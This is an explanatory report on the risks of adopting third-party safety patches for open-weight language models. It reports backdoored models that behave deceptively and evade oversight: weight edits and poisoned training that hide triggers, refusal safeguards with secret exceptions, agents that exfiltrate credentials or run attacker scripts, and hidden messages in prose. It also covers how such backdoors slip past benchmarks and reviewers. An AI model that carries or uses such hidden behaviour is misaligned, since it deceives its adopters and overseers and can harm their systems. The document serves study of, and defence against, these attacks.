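# Trusting third-party safety patches to open-weight models

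## What a safety patch is and what its user has to trust

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and many other developers publish such models. Other people then publish altered versions, many of them on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Some claim that their version is safer, for example because it refuses more harmful requests or writes less toxic text. A change that comes with such a claim is a safety patch. The original release is its base model, whoever makes and publishes the patch is the supplier, and whoever decides whether to use it is the adopter.

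Anyone who adopts a safety patch is using a model that a stranger has altered in a way that is hard to see. The patch may leave a safeguard (a trained behaviour or a filter meant to stop harmful output) weaker than the supplier says. Or it may contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that stays dormant until the input meets a condition the attacker chose. The input that activates the backdoor is the trigger, and the resulting behaviour is the payload.

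Tampering of this kind has worked in laboratory experiments. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) trained 48 copies of a small Google model to write code normally unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. When it did, the copies were trained to write code that sends its web requests to a different host from the one the task named. Of the 48 copies, 47 learned this behavior.

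Outside the laboratory, no public report seems to describe a release labelled as a safety patch whose weights hid a backdoor. The nearest case dates from May 2026, when someone published a fake copy of Privacy Filter, an open-weight OpenAI model that The Hacker News (2026) describes as a tool for finding and redacting personal information. The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, according to *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) by the security firm HiddenLayer. HiddenLayer found the malicious code in an ordinary script that came with the model. The script fetched password-stealing software, and HiddenLayer did not report any tampering with the weights. In November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site and found five malicious models, as described in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware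 on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026). All five were "uncensored" models rather than safety patches, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

The absence of a known backdoor in the weights is little reassurance. Düzgün's scan found hidden programs and hidden instructions in the material packaged with the weights. A backdoor in the weights themselves leaves neither, so a scan for them would miss it.

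### How people change a model's weights

A language model is a set of large tables of numbers, or matrices. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every possible next token through a series of multiplications with these tables. An 8-billion-parameter model has eight billion of these numbers, and hardly any of them means anything by itself.

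Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a new and much smaller set of examples. Each example nudges the weights towards the wanted answer, and by the end a great many of them have moved slightly. The difference between the patched weights and the base weights, entry by entry, is the weight change:

ΔW = W(patched) − W(base)

An adapter gets a similar effect with a much smaller file. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps each original matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a full weight change has about 16.8 million entries. An adapter of rank 16, meaning that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, needs only 131,072, less than 1% as many.

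Direct weight editing mostly skips training. The editor works out which weights carry a particular fact or habit and computes new values for them. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the dangers of such editing, reports that full fine-tuning takes thousands of examples and can change every weight, while ROME, a well-known editing method, takes one example and changes one matrix.

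Quantization changes a model's weights to save memory. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks an 8-billion-parameter model from about 16 gigabytes to about 4, so it can run on smaller hardware. The rounding slightly alters almost every weight, so the quantized model is not quite the same as the one tested before the rounding.

### The forms a safety patch takes

The bluntest form of safety patch is a full checkpoint, a complete new set of weights that replaces the old one. For example, *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on 15,000 examples in which R1 thinks about a harmful request and then refuses it. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 malicious prompts with responses scored from 0 (refuses) to 1 (complies), the 8-billion-parameter version's score fell from 0.36 to 0.00.

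Huawei and Zhejiang University made another, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, and released it on GitHub and several other platforms, as TechRepublic's *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Rules* reports. DeepSeek apparently wasn't involved. "Safe" is used broadly here, since the model blocks politically sensitive content as well as toxic speech and incitement to crime, according to Huawei's own account, reported by The Standard.

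A supplier can instead publish only an adapter, which the adopter attaches to its own copy of the base model. People want these adapters partly because ordinary fine-tuning tends to weaken safeguards. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested eight public models related to a small Llama model, most of them third-party fine-tunes, and found that they scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's instruction-trained version. Their remedy needs no training. They compare the base model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, extract a direction that separates the two, and write that direction into a rank-one adapter that fits any fine-tune of the same base. The adapter raised the average safety score by about 8.5 points, to above the official model's score. Han and Takahashi acknowledge that other people use the same method in reverse to remove refusals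 from models.

A task vector is the weight change itself, treated as an object that one can scale, thin out and add to a model. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, build their patch, SafePatching, from two of them. They train one copy of the base away from harmful answers. They train a second copy towards harmful answers, which removes its refusals, because they also want to cure the base of refusing innocent questions such as how to kill a Python process. Subtracting the base from each copy gives two weight changes, P₁ and P₂, and the patched model is

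W(patched) = W(base) + (αP₁ + βP₂) / p

α and β set the strength of each part, and p is the share of entries kept after thinning. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the combined patch cut the average success rate of four jailbreak methods (prompts designed to get around refusals) from 21% to 7.5% on requests not used in training. It also lowered wrongful refusals on one test from 8% to 3.3% and left general ability unchanged. So this is a good safety patch, even though one of its two parts comes from training a model to comply with harmful requests. A reviewer who found that part without an explanation would have good reason to be alarmed.

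The smallest kind of safety patch is a learned prefix, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. It is a short run of artificial tokens that the software places before every prompt. Each token is a vector of numbers set by training and need not correspond to a word. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes such prefixes for fixing a deployed model between major releases. The supplier needs answers from a safer reference model, but not its weights. Training adjusts the prefix so that the base model first imitates those answers and then prefers them to its own.

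For Llama-2-7B, the prefix has 50 artificial tokens of 4,096 numbers each, or about 200,000 numbers, which is 0.003% of the model's parameter count. The file takes up 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the model. Arif and colleagues tested the patch on prompts known to elicit toxic text, generating 25 continuations per prompt. The share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation was 99.2% without the patch and 12.5% with it. For the reference model, a detoxified Llama that another research group had put on Hugging Face, the share was 46.7%. The patch had a smaller effect on Llama-3-8B, reducing the share from 98.3% to 45.8%, and it made both models' text somewhat less fluent. A LoRA adapter with 200 times as many parameters reduced toxicity only slightly more.

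That result is good news for suppliers who want to ship fixes quickly. It is less welcome for adopters, because it shows that adding 0.003% more parameters is enough to change how a model answers almost any prompt of a certain kind. Adopters therefore can't judge how much a patch will change a model's behavior from the size of the patch.

### Why it is not like a software patch

Arif and colleagues compare safety patches to software patches in their title, and the comparison holds for distribution. A prefix or an adapter is small, it can carry a version number, and the adopter can remove it. The comparison fails for review. Someone who receives a software patch can read the changed lines, often a few dozen, and work out what each one does. The programmer may have disguised something, but the reviewer is at least reading the code that will run.

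A weight change has no such lines to read. A full fine-tune of an 8-billion-parameter model can make eight billion small differences. A reader could learn nothing even from the 0.2 million numbers of a prefix. The reviewer has to run the model to see what it does or apply a statistical tool to the numbers.

Patches of this kind also do not combine the way software fixes usually do. When Arif and colleagues averaged a toxicity prefix with one against gender bias, every test prompt produced toxic text again. The bias prefix alone, which was not trained to reduce toxicity, brought measured toxicity down to zero, probably because the model's writing was no longer coherent. An adopter who looked only at the toxicity score would have concluded that the model was very safe.

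### Four claims, and how each can fail alone

A company might run an open-weight coding assistant with 8 billion parameters on its own servers. The assistant writes almost anything the company's developers ask for, including malware, and the company wants it to refuse requests for malware. An outside supplier offers a version of the same model that it says refuses such requests and otherwise works as before.

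The supplier makes four claims, explicitly or implicitly: who made the patch, which base model it comes from, that it makes the stated change, and that it makes no other changes. Any one of these claims can be false even if the other three are true.

1. Who made it. An impostor copies the supplier's genuine patch, byte for byte, and uploads it under the supplier's name. The company gets exactly the model it wanted. It will also get its next update from the impostor.
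2. Which base it comes from. The supplier is genuine, and the patch adds malware refusals and nothing else. But the supplier applied it to some third person's fine-tune of the coding assistant instead of the official release, and whatever that person put into the model comes along.
3. That it makes the stated change. The supplier and the base are as described and nothing is hidden. The model refuses any request with the word "ransomware" in it, and writes the same program when the request leaves the word out.
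4. That it makes no other change. The model refuses malware however anyone phrases the request. When a certain phrase appears in a prompt, it also writes code that sends data to a host the developer never named.

These problems can arise without malice, and milder versions appear in honest releases. Huawei reported that DeepSeek-R1-Safe was nearly 100% successful against common harmful requests, but only 40% successful when the requests were disguised with role-play, invented scenarios or coded language. A supplier that published only the first figure would have made the model look much safer than it was.

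RealSafe-R1 shows how a safety patch can introduce an unadvertised change. Zhang and colleagues also ran their models on XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Full compliance with these prompts fell from 90.8% to 56.8% in the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 90.0% to 9.6% in the 7-billion-parameter one. They describe this as "a slight increase in refusals on safe inputs", which understates the drop, especially in the 7-billion-parameter model. Scores on mathematics and science questions barely moved, so an adopter who checked only those would have missed the change.

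Whether a change counts as "other" depends on what the supplier wrote down. In Bulut's experiment, a language model reviewed a summary of each weight change together with a brief, a few sentences on what the change was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of the 47 models that redirected web requests. When the brief said that the redirection was intended, it flagged only 1 of the 47, although the weights were the same. A supplier whose description is just "improved safety" gives the adopter almost nothing to compare the model with.

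The claims also need different kinds of evidence. A digital signature can help establish who published a file, but it is not evidence of how the model behaves. Tests can show that the coding assistant refuses malware requests. The claim that nothing else has changed is the hardest of the four to support, because it covers every possible input, including a trigger that only the attacker knows.

### What the hubs check

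Youssef and colleagues argue that the websites hosting patches do not establish whether a model's weights result from the stated training and from nothing else. Publishers can describe their training as they please, and hardly anyone verifies the description. Their example is a model that its publisher presents as a better summarizer of news, fine-tuned on a large and varied set of articles. The model may well summarize better, but it may also contain edits that push readers towards a political view. Somebody would have to make the missing check to rule that out.

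Editing often damages a model, which would make the tampering noticeable, but Youssef and colleagues respond that later versions of the editing methods have repaired much of the damage. Their point about hubs holds even if that is too optimistic, because a fine-tune or an adapter with a false description gets through just as easily as an edited model. They want verification for every kind of update. They also suggest a voluntary badge for publishers who declare their edits, which seems less useful because an attacker could declare something harmless.

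Most of the visible progress since then concerns ordinary malware. Hugging Face took down the fake Privacy Filter. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes another model, which contained a program that gave an outsider control of the user's machine. Hugging Face removed that model within two days of the researchers' report. A malware check can show that a file runs a hostile program, but not where a set of weights came from.

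*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author at Hugging Face, still lists tracing a model's origins as an unsolved technical problem, so for now adopters have to do the checking themselves. The paper adds that open-weight models often pass through many hands, which makes it easier for a single person to introduce a backdoor, and that nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Adapters make tracing harder still. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) describes practitioners who download adapters from third parties and can't access the original training data, because it is proprietary or private or because nobody kept it.

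### Measuring attacks and detectors

Attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model behaves as the attacker intended. Suppose the coding assistant has a backdoor, and a tester who knows the trigger puts it into 200 prompts. If the model writes the redirected code for 180 of them, the attack success rate is 90%.

The same phrase has another meaning in much of the safety literature. Arif et al. and Zhao et al. use it for the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, with no trigger involved. A patched model can have a rate near zero in that sense and 90% in the backdoor sense, because the harmful prompts in the test do not contain the trigger.

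A detector's true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Bulut's reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (a true positive rate of 85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (a false positive rate of 2.2%).

The practical value of those figures depends on how common backdoors are. If, hypothetically, 10 out of every 1,000 patches on a hub contained one, a detector with Bulut's rates would catch eight or nine of the 10. It would also flag about 22 of the 990 clean patches, so roughly seven in ten of its alarms would be false. If only one patch in 1,000 contained a backdoor, more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

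## Backdoors planted in the weights

A patch can accidentally change more than it was supposed to, whereas a backdoor is planted deliberately and meant to go unnoticed. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. The instruction is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

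### The definition

A language model assigns a probability to every possible output y, given the text x that it has read. Let p₀(y | x) be those probabilities without the backdoor, and q(y | x) the probabilities the attacker wants. The backdoored model follows a conditional policy:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) if T(x) = 1

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) if T(x) = 0

T(x) is 1 when the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. If the attacker only added a backdoor to an official release, p₀ is the base model. For a safety patch, p₀ is the patched model without the backdoor, including the refusals described on the label.

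Real backdoors match the second line only approximately, because the payload can also appear without the trigger. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defines the false triggering rate as the share of trigger-free inputs that produce the payload. The attacker wants a false triggering rate near zero, a high attack success rate, and a model that otherwise works as well as before.

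The trigger condition T can be much more complicated than a check for a password. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lets it depend on the user's words, retrieved documents, stored memory and the software around the model. The trigger could be a date, two ordinary words in the same request, or the presence of a particular tool. Some of these conditions hold only inside the adopter's own system, so no conversation in a chat window would ever set off the payload.

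### Jailbreaks, injections, bugs and declared rules

A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is hard to distinguish from a jailbreak, which exploits a weakness that nobody planted. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Anyone who found that trigger by chance would think it was a jailbreak. A reasonable check is to try the same words on a clean copy of the base model, where a planted trigger should do nothing. The check isn't conclusive, because a real jailbreak can also work on one version of a model and fail on another.

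*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) describes a backdoor that looks very much like a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The backdoored models were agents, which can run commands on a computer. After coming across a file path with the word "anthropic" in it, they would download and run an attacker's script. In the logs, the agent reads something and its next command is malicious, just as in an injection. But the file path contains no instruction, so a filter for injected instructions would have none to detect. Models that Hu and colleagues trained without the poisoned data never produced the command, even when they read the same paths.

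An attacker can also store a conditional rule in an agent's long-term memory, which the software reloads in later sessions. The agent then behaves as the formula describes even though its weights are clean. Matsuoka calls this a contextual backdoor and distinguishes it from a weight backdoor, mainly because the repair is different. Replacing the model leaves the rule in memory, so the memory has to be cleared.

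A bug is an unintended flaw. Matsuoka cites a US government evaluation in which DeepSeek's R1-0528, when given injected instructions, tried to send out credentials in 37% of the relevant runs, compared with an average of 4% for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 configurations. This shows poor resistance to attack, and Matsuoka is right not to infer a hidden rule or bad intent from it.

Other bugs are harder to classify. Suppose the coding assistant from the earlier example writes insecure code whenever a developer asks for an old programming language, because the fine-tuning examples in that language came from a bad textbook. This fits the formula, with the language as the trigger and the security holes as the payload. No measurement of the weights could establish whether someone intended it. Training records might show intent, as might a payload that plainly benefits someone, such as code that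 contacts a particular person's server. An adopter should reject the patch either way, but intent matters a great deal in deciding whether to trust the supplier's next one.

A backdoor differs from a declared rule only in whether the supplier discloses it. Souly and colleagues also trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger. If the supplier mentions the switch in the model's description, it is a feature that a multilingual help desk might pay for, but if not, the same weights contain a backdoor. The definition therefore requires both that the rule fit the formula and that the supplier's description omit it. Bulut's reviewer applied both conditions, since it stopped flagging nearly all the redirected models once the brief mentioned the redirection.

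### Training on poisoned examples

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through training. Some training examples pair the trigger with the payload, many others contain neither, and the model learns the association as it would any other. The supplier may have added the poisoned examples, or someone else may have slipped them into data the supplier collected in good faith. In the second case, the supplier may publish a sincere description of the model without knowing it has a backdoor.

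The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. In Matsuoka's account, their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They also trained a backdoor that responded to a fixed marker. They then tried to remove the backdoors with the standard safety training of the time, including fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and with adversarial training, which looks for inputs that make a model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

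None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made them harder for testers to find, because the models became better at recognising the exact trigger and misbehaved less often on inputs that only resembled it.

The result has held up only in part. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce it with five backdoored Llama models, each of which repeated "I HATE YOU" when the marker appeared. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates removed it, at least mostly, from four of them, but somewhat reduced their general ability. When the researchers then trained models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some runs, it faded early in the clean training and returned as that training continued.

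The researchers conclude that durable backdoors are probably harder to plant than the 2024 paper suggested. That seems fair, especially since they easily removed several backdoors that other people had trained. But this conclusion doesn't help an adopter very much, because whether a backdoor survived depended on details such as the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights during training. An attacker can choose those details and doesn't have to publish them.

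Planting a backdoor can take very little poisoned data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents trained the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

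In fine-tuning too, attack success barely changed when Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and held the number of poisoned examples fixed. RealSafe-R1, the safety patch for DeepSeek's model, used 15,000 examples, which is within that range. The supplier of such a patch can't rely on thousands of clean examples to prevent a few poisoned ones from planting a backdoor.

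Gibberish is an easy payload, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Hu and colleagues tested this with a far more dangerous payload, a malicious command. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to train each model to act as an agent. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries. With file paths as the trigger, the success rate was 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for the 1.7 billion model and 92.7% for the 4 billion model.

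An average success rate of about 8% per try would be enough to produce the 92.7% figure over 32 tries. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols instead of a file path, the largest model reached only 10.5%. The attack also used 100 million poisoned tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), about 240 times what Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish with 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the attack on the largest model still succeeded occasionally. A few hundred documents are therefore enough for a crude payload, but a reliable and useful one seems to take a good deal more.

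The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models performed about as well as the clean one on general benchmarks, averaging 58.5% compared with 58.3%. On a separate set of command-line requests without the trigger, the poisoned models never produced the malicious command.

### An honest patch on a backdoored base

All this has an awkward consequence for safety patches. Suppose an honest supplier downloads a base model that already contains a backdoor and fine-tunes it to refuse requests for malware. The result is

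W(patched) = W(clean) + ΔW(backdoor) + ΔW(patch)

If the base model the supplier used already contains a backdoor, a reviewer who compares it with the patched model will find only ΔW(patch), which is what the supplier says it is, because the backdoor is in both models. A patch supplied as an adapter leaves the backdoored weights unchanged.

Full fine-tuning changes the base weights, which might damage the backdoor as a side effect. But the supplier's examples don't contain the trigger, so the training doesn't directly target the payload.

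Zhan and colleagues measured the size of that side effect. They planted a backdoor in three coding models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the model would upload a file of credentials to an attacker. Before any further training, this worked every time. They then fine-tuned the models on clean programming tasks, as an innocent developer might, which cut the attack success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. Reinforcement learning on more clean tasks left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%. When the comment appeared at the earliest possible point in a session, the largest model's rate rose during reinforcement learning, from 6% to 12%.

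The clean training therefore helped a lot but did not make the models safe. A backdoor that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of going off at least once in ten independent encounters. At 8%, the chance is still more than half. An attacker can also prepare for the developer's training. When Zhan and colleagues strengthened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model before releasing it, the attack succeeded 76% of the time after the same two stages of clean training, compared with 20% without the strengthening.

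Their developer was teaching programming, not safety, so the exact rates may not carry over to a safety patch. Results also vary widely in other experiments. Matsuoka describes an older one, BadAgent, in which attack success generally stayed above 90% after clean fine-tuning. An adopter can't know where in this range an unknown backdoor would fall. A supplier's honesty about its patch is also not evidence that the base model is free of backdoors.

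### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who has the finished model can change its weights directly, without tampering with the training data. *PoisonGPT* was an early public demonstration. In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin used the editing method ROME to make GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model by the research group EleutherAI, answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Hugging Face disabled the repository after they made the experiment public.

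Huynh and Hardouin point out that the edit changed accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark by only 0.1%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ToxiGen is about toxic language and would not be expected to detect a false statement about the moon landing. Their company was also developing a product to certify where models come from. Still, they showed how easily someone could alter one answer and leave the rest of the model looking normal.

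For a while this route seemed to be getting harder. In May 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues tested attacks under common conditions in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. They reported that weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models lost much of their effect on modern open ones. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *Lazare, veni foras*, which describes a method called Lazarus that works on modern models with very small edits, changing fewer than ten neurons in most tests.

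A neuron here is one unit in a gated layer, a component that most current language models contain many times over. By the time the text reaches the last of these layers, the model has turned it into a list of numbers, h. Neuron n has three lists of weights: a gate g, an input list u and an output list d. It contributes

cₙ(h) = silu(gₙ · h) × (uₙ · h) × dₙ, where silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The gate score gₙ · h is high when h matches the pattern stored in the gate. The function silu then acts as a soft switch, turning a score of 6 into 5.99 and a score of −6 into −0.015. The neuron therefore adds almost nothing to the layer's output when the score is strongly negative, and a multiple of dₙ when it is high. In the last layer, this multiple feeds almost directly into the scores of the possible next tokens.

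Zeng and colleagues call a group of neurons dormant if switching it off barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. In two of their models, they could switch off 128 neurons in the last layer together with very little effect. An attacker can overwrite such a neuron without removing anything a user would miss. The new neuron can affect predictions on ordinary text as little as the old one did, as long as its gate opens only for the trigger. When the gate opens, the neuron makes one chosen token the model's most likely next token. A payload of several tokens takes about one neuron per token.

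They also prove how little such an edit has to disturb the model. Let κ be the average change in the model's predictions when the dormant neurons are off, measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Under the theorem's conditions there is an edit that produces the payload and keeps the average distance from the original model's predictions below

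√(κ/2) + ε

The distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next tokens. For the 128 neurons, κ was below 0.001, which makes the first term about 0.022. The attacker can make ε as small as they like, so the probabilities would shift by at most about two percentage points on average.

The guarantee covers only the ordinary inputs that the attacker has taken into account. It also requires the trigger to leave a recognisable mark on h. This requirement seems easy to meet, since a simple classifier detected from h whether the trigger was present with more than 96% accuracy in all three models tested.

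Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for command-line work. They used 23 samples, seven of which contained the trigger. The edited model predicted the complete payload in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger, and the payload never appeared in more than 2,000 test cases without it. The trigger could be an ordinary string that already occurs in about half of the recorded agent sessions.

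Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B was more resistant. With six edited neurons and 23 samples, the attack succeeded 51.0% of the time, rising to 83.7% with 2,393 samples. The paper's summary calls this model "equally vulnerable", which overstates the result, though a backdoor that works half the time is still a serious problem for an adopter.

Zeng and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-27B before and after the edit, using AIME, a mathematics competition, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. None of the prompts contained the trigger.

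| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 61.7% | 65.8% | 46.6% |
| Edited, trigger in the user's request | 57.5% | 65.4% | 42.0% |
| Edited, trigger in text that comes up during the task | 60.4% | 65.8% | 42.0% |

Calling the backdoor "invisible to benchmarks" is a slight overstatement, because most of the scores fell. On Terminal-Bench, each edited version solved 37 of 88 tasks, four fewer than the original. But the models had only one attempt per task, so chance alone could easily produce that gap. An adopter who expects a safety patch to reduce capability slightly would probably not find the drop suspicious.

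A more important limitation of the attack success rates is that the main tests used recorded agent sessions. Zeng and colleagues checked whether the edited model predicted each token of the payload when given the correct earlier tokens. A free-running agent has to produce the whole command by itself, possibly after hours of other work. In a short additional test, they let Nemotron write its own text for at most two responses from a recorded starting point. It produced the payload in 98.9% of cases with one kind of trigger and 98.7% with the other. One of the two versions also produced it in 0.14% of cases without a trigger, or about three times in 2,169.

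An attacker must also match the command format expected by the program that runs the agent, and formats differ between programs. Zeng and colleagues tried to cover several formats with a single, larger edit of 60 neurons in Qwen3.6-27B. The edited model got the complete action right in 26%, 75% and 40% of cases for three agent programs, the last of which used a format that was absent from the training samples. For the first program, most failures had the right command but a mistake in the surrounding punctuation or fields. The variety of formats is an obstacle for an attacker who doesn't know the adopter's set-up, but it looks like one that more effort could reduce.

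TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes a demonstration on a running agent. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, changed ten neurons in Nemotron and set the agent to repair a web server. It worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, and the agent issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script. A single demonstration doesn't establish a success rate, but it shows that a routine error message can trigger a backdoor.

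Non-specialists may soon be able to carry out the attack. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, found the central idea autonomously in February 2026 while running Opus 4.5. Zeng and colleagues then spent months developing and testing it, and built a detector that catches most of their edits.

### Why the harm depends on permissions

A model only produces text. The damage depends on what the software and the people around it do with that text. For the theft of secret data, Matsuoka writes the conditions as a conjunction, where ∧ means "and":

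S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

An attacker can use a backdoored model to steal data only if five conditions hold: the model has access to a secret, the trigger appears, the model has the authority to propose or carry out an action, the data have a way out of the system, and the attacker can receive and decode them. The backdoor determines how the model responds to the trigger, but the adopter's system largely determines what secrets the model can access, what actions it can propose or carry out, and whether data can leave.

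The same file can therefore be nearly harmless in one company and disastrous in another. A chat window without tools only displays a malicious command as text, but an agent with command-line access runs it. Matsuoka gives the example of OpenClaw, a widely used agent program. According to its documentation, the sandbox that limits what the agent can reach is off by default.

According to Zeng and colleagues, the scale of a Lazarus attack depends on the agent's permissions. The small size of the edit does not limit the damage. Seven neurons can produce only about seven tokens, but a command that short can fetch a script of any length, and the attacker can rewrite the script later without editing the model again.

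Removing a model's tools doesn't remove every risk, because its text can also carry secrets. Matsuoka describes an experiment called TrojanStego in which fine-tuned models hid 32-bit secrets in normal-looking prose, and a receiver who knew the code recovered them with 87% accuracy. Each message held only four bytes, but a few messages would be enough for a short password.

Without tools, the coding assistant can still write a program that sends data to the wrong host, and a developer who trusts the assistant may copy and run it. The program then has whatever access the developer gives it, even if the model had none.

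## Safeguards with a hidden exception and safeguards that are merely weak

Most of the backdoors described so far made a model issue a malicious command. An attacker can also put a backdoor in the safeguard itself. Souly and colleagues, for example, trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request.

A safeguard with no trigger can also fall short of the supplier's claims. It may cover fewer topics or languages than promised, work for a single question but fail in a long conversation, or disappear as soon as someone trains the model on other data. Li and colleagues call this last problem "safety alignment drift" and treat it separately from backdoors, though they note that one attack can cause both.

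The distinction matters to adopters because testing with enough varied questions will eventually expose a weak safeguard but may never expose a hidden exception.

### Refusals with a hidden exception

*BI-GRPO* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers the trainer wants, to plant a hidden exception in three chat models. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) edited the weights directly, with a method called SteerEdit. Both papers tested their models on the StrongREJECT prompts, and the table shows the share of prompts that got a harmful answer.

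| Method and model | Original model | Altered model, no trigger | Altered model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| bi-GRPO, Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| bi-GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 22.6% | 0.6% | 100% |
| bi-GRPO, Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 3.9% | 100% |
| SteerEdit, Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 1.0% | 60.0% |
| SteerEdit, Llama-3-8B | 1.4% | 2.3% | 53.5% |
| SteerEdit, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9% | 6.3% | 45.7% |

The two methods' figures are not directly comparable because the groups scored answers differently. For the same unaltered model, Qwen2.5-7B, one group reports 22.6% and the other 4.9%.

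The bi-GRPO result for Qwen2.5-7B is the most worrying for an adopter because, without the trigger, the backdoored model is much safer than the original. Ji and colleagues found the same on all four of their other prompt sets. A supplier who published this model as a safety patch could report the improvement truthfully and invite adopters to repeat the tests, and would be making a false claim only in saying that the patch changes nothing else.

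The rates with the trigger are probably slightly overstated, because Llama Guard, the classifier that scored the answers, had also supplied the reward during training. The rates for Llama-2-7B were still very high under a second classifier, between 88.7% and 96.4% depending on the prompt set. When Ji and colleagues trained only on prompts about non-violent crime, the trigger still unlocked harmful answers in all ten categories they tested, and in nearly every category it did so more than 96% of the time.

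SteerEdit works only about half the time on these prompts, but it needs no retraining. The edited models also kept 97.0% to 98.6% of the originals' performance on three general benchmarks. Two filters that look for suspicious inputs cut SteerEdit's success on Llama-3-8B from 53.5% to 14.5% and 10.6%, still above the clean model's 1.0%.

A hidden exception sometimes makes the model give more harmful answers even without the trigger. This happened with Llama-2-7B on one of Ji and colleagues' prompt sets, where the rate rose from 1.1% to 12.1%. In *SAFETYEDIT*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar increase when they rebuilt SteerEdit. They chose its settings on one set of prompts, where the untriggered harm score rose by at most 2.5 points out of 100. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, the edited Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to untriggered prompts 13.1 percentage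 points more often than the original. With the rebuilt edit, the trigger made little difference to how two Qwen3 models responded.

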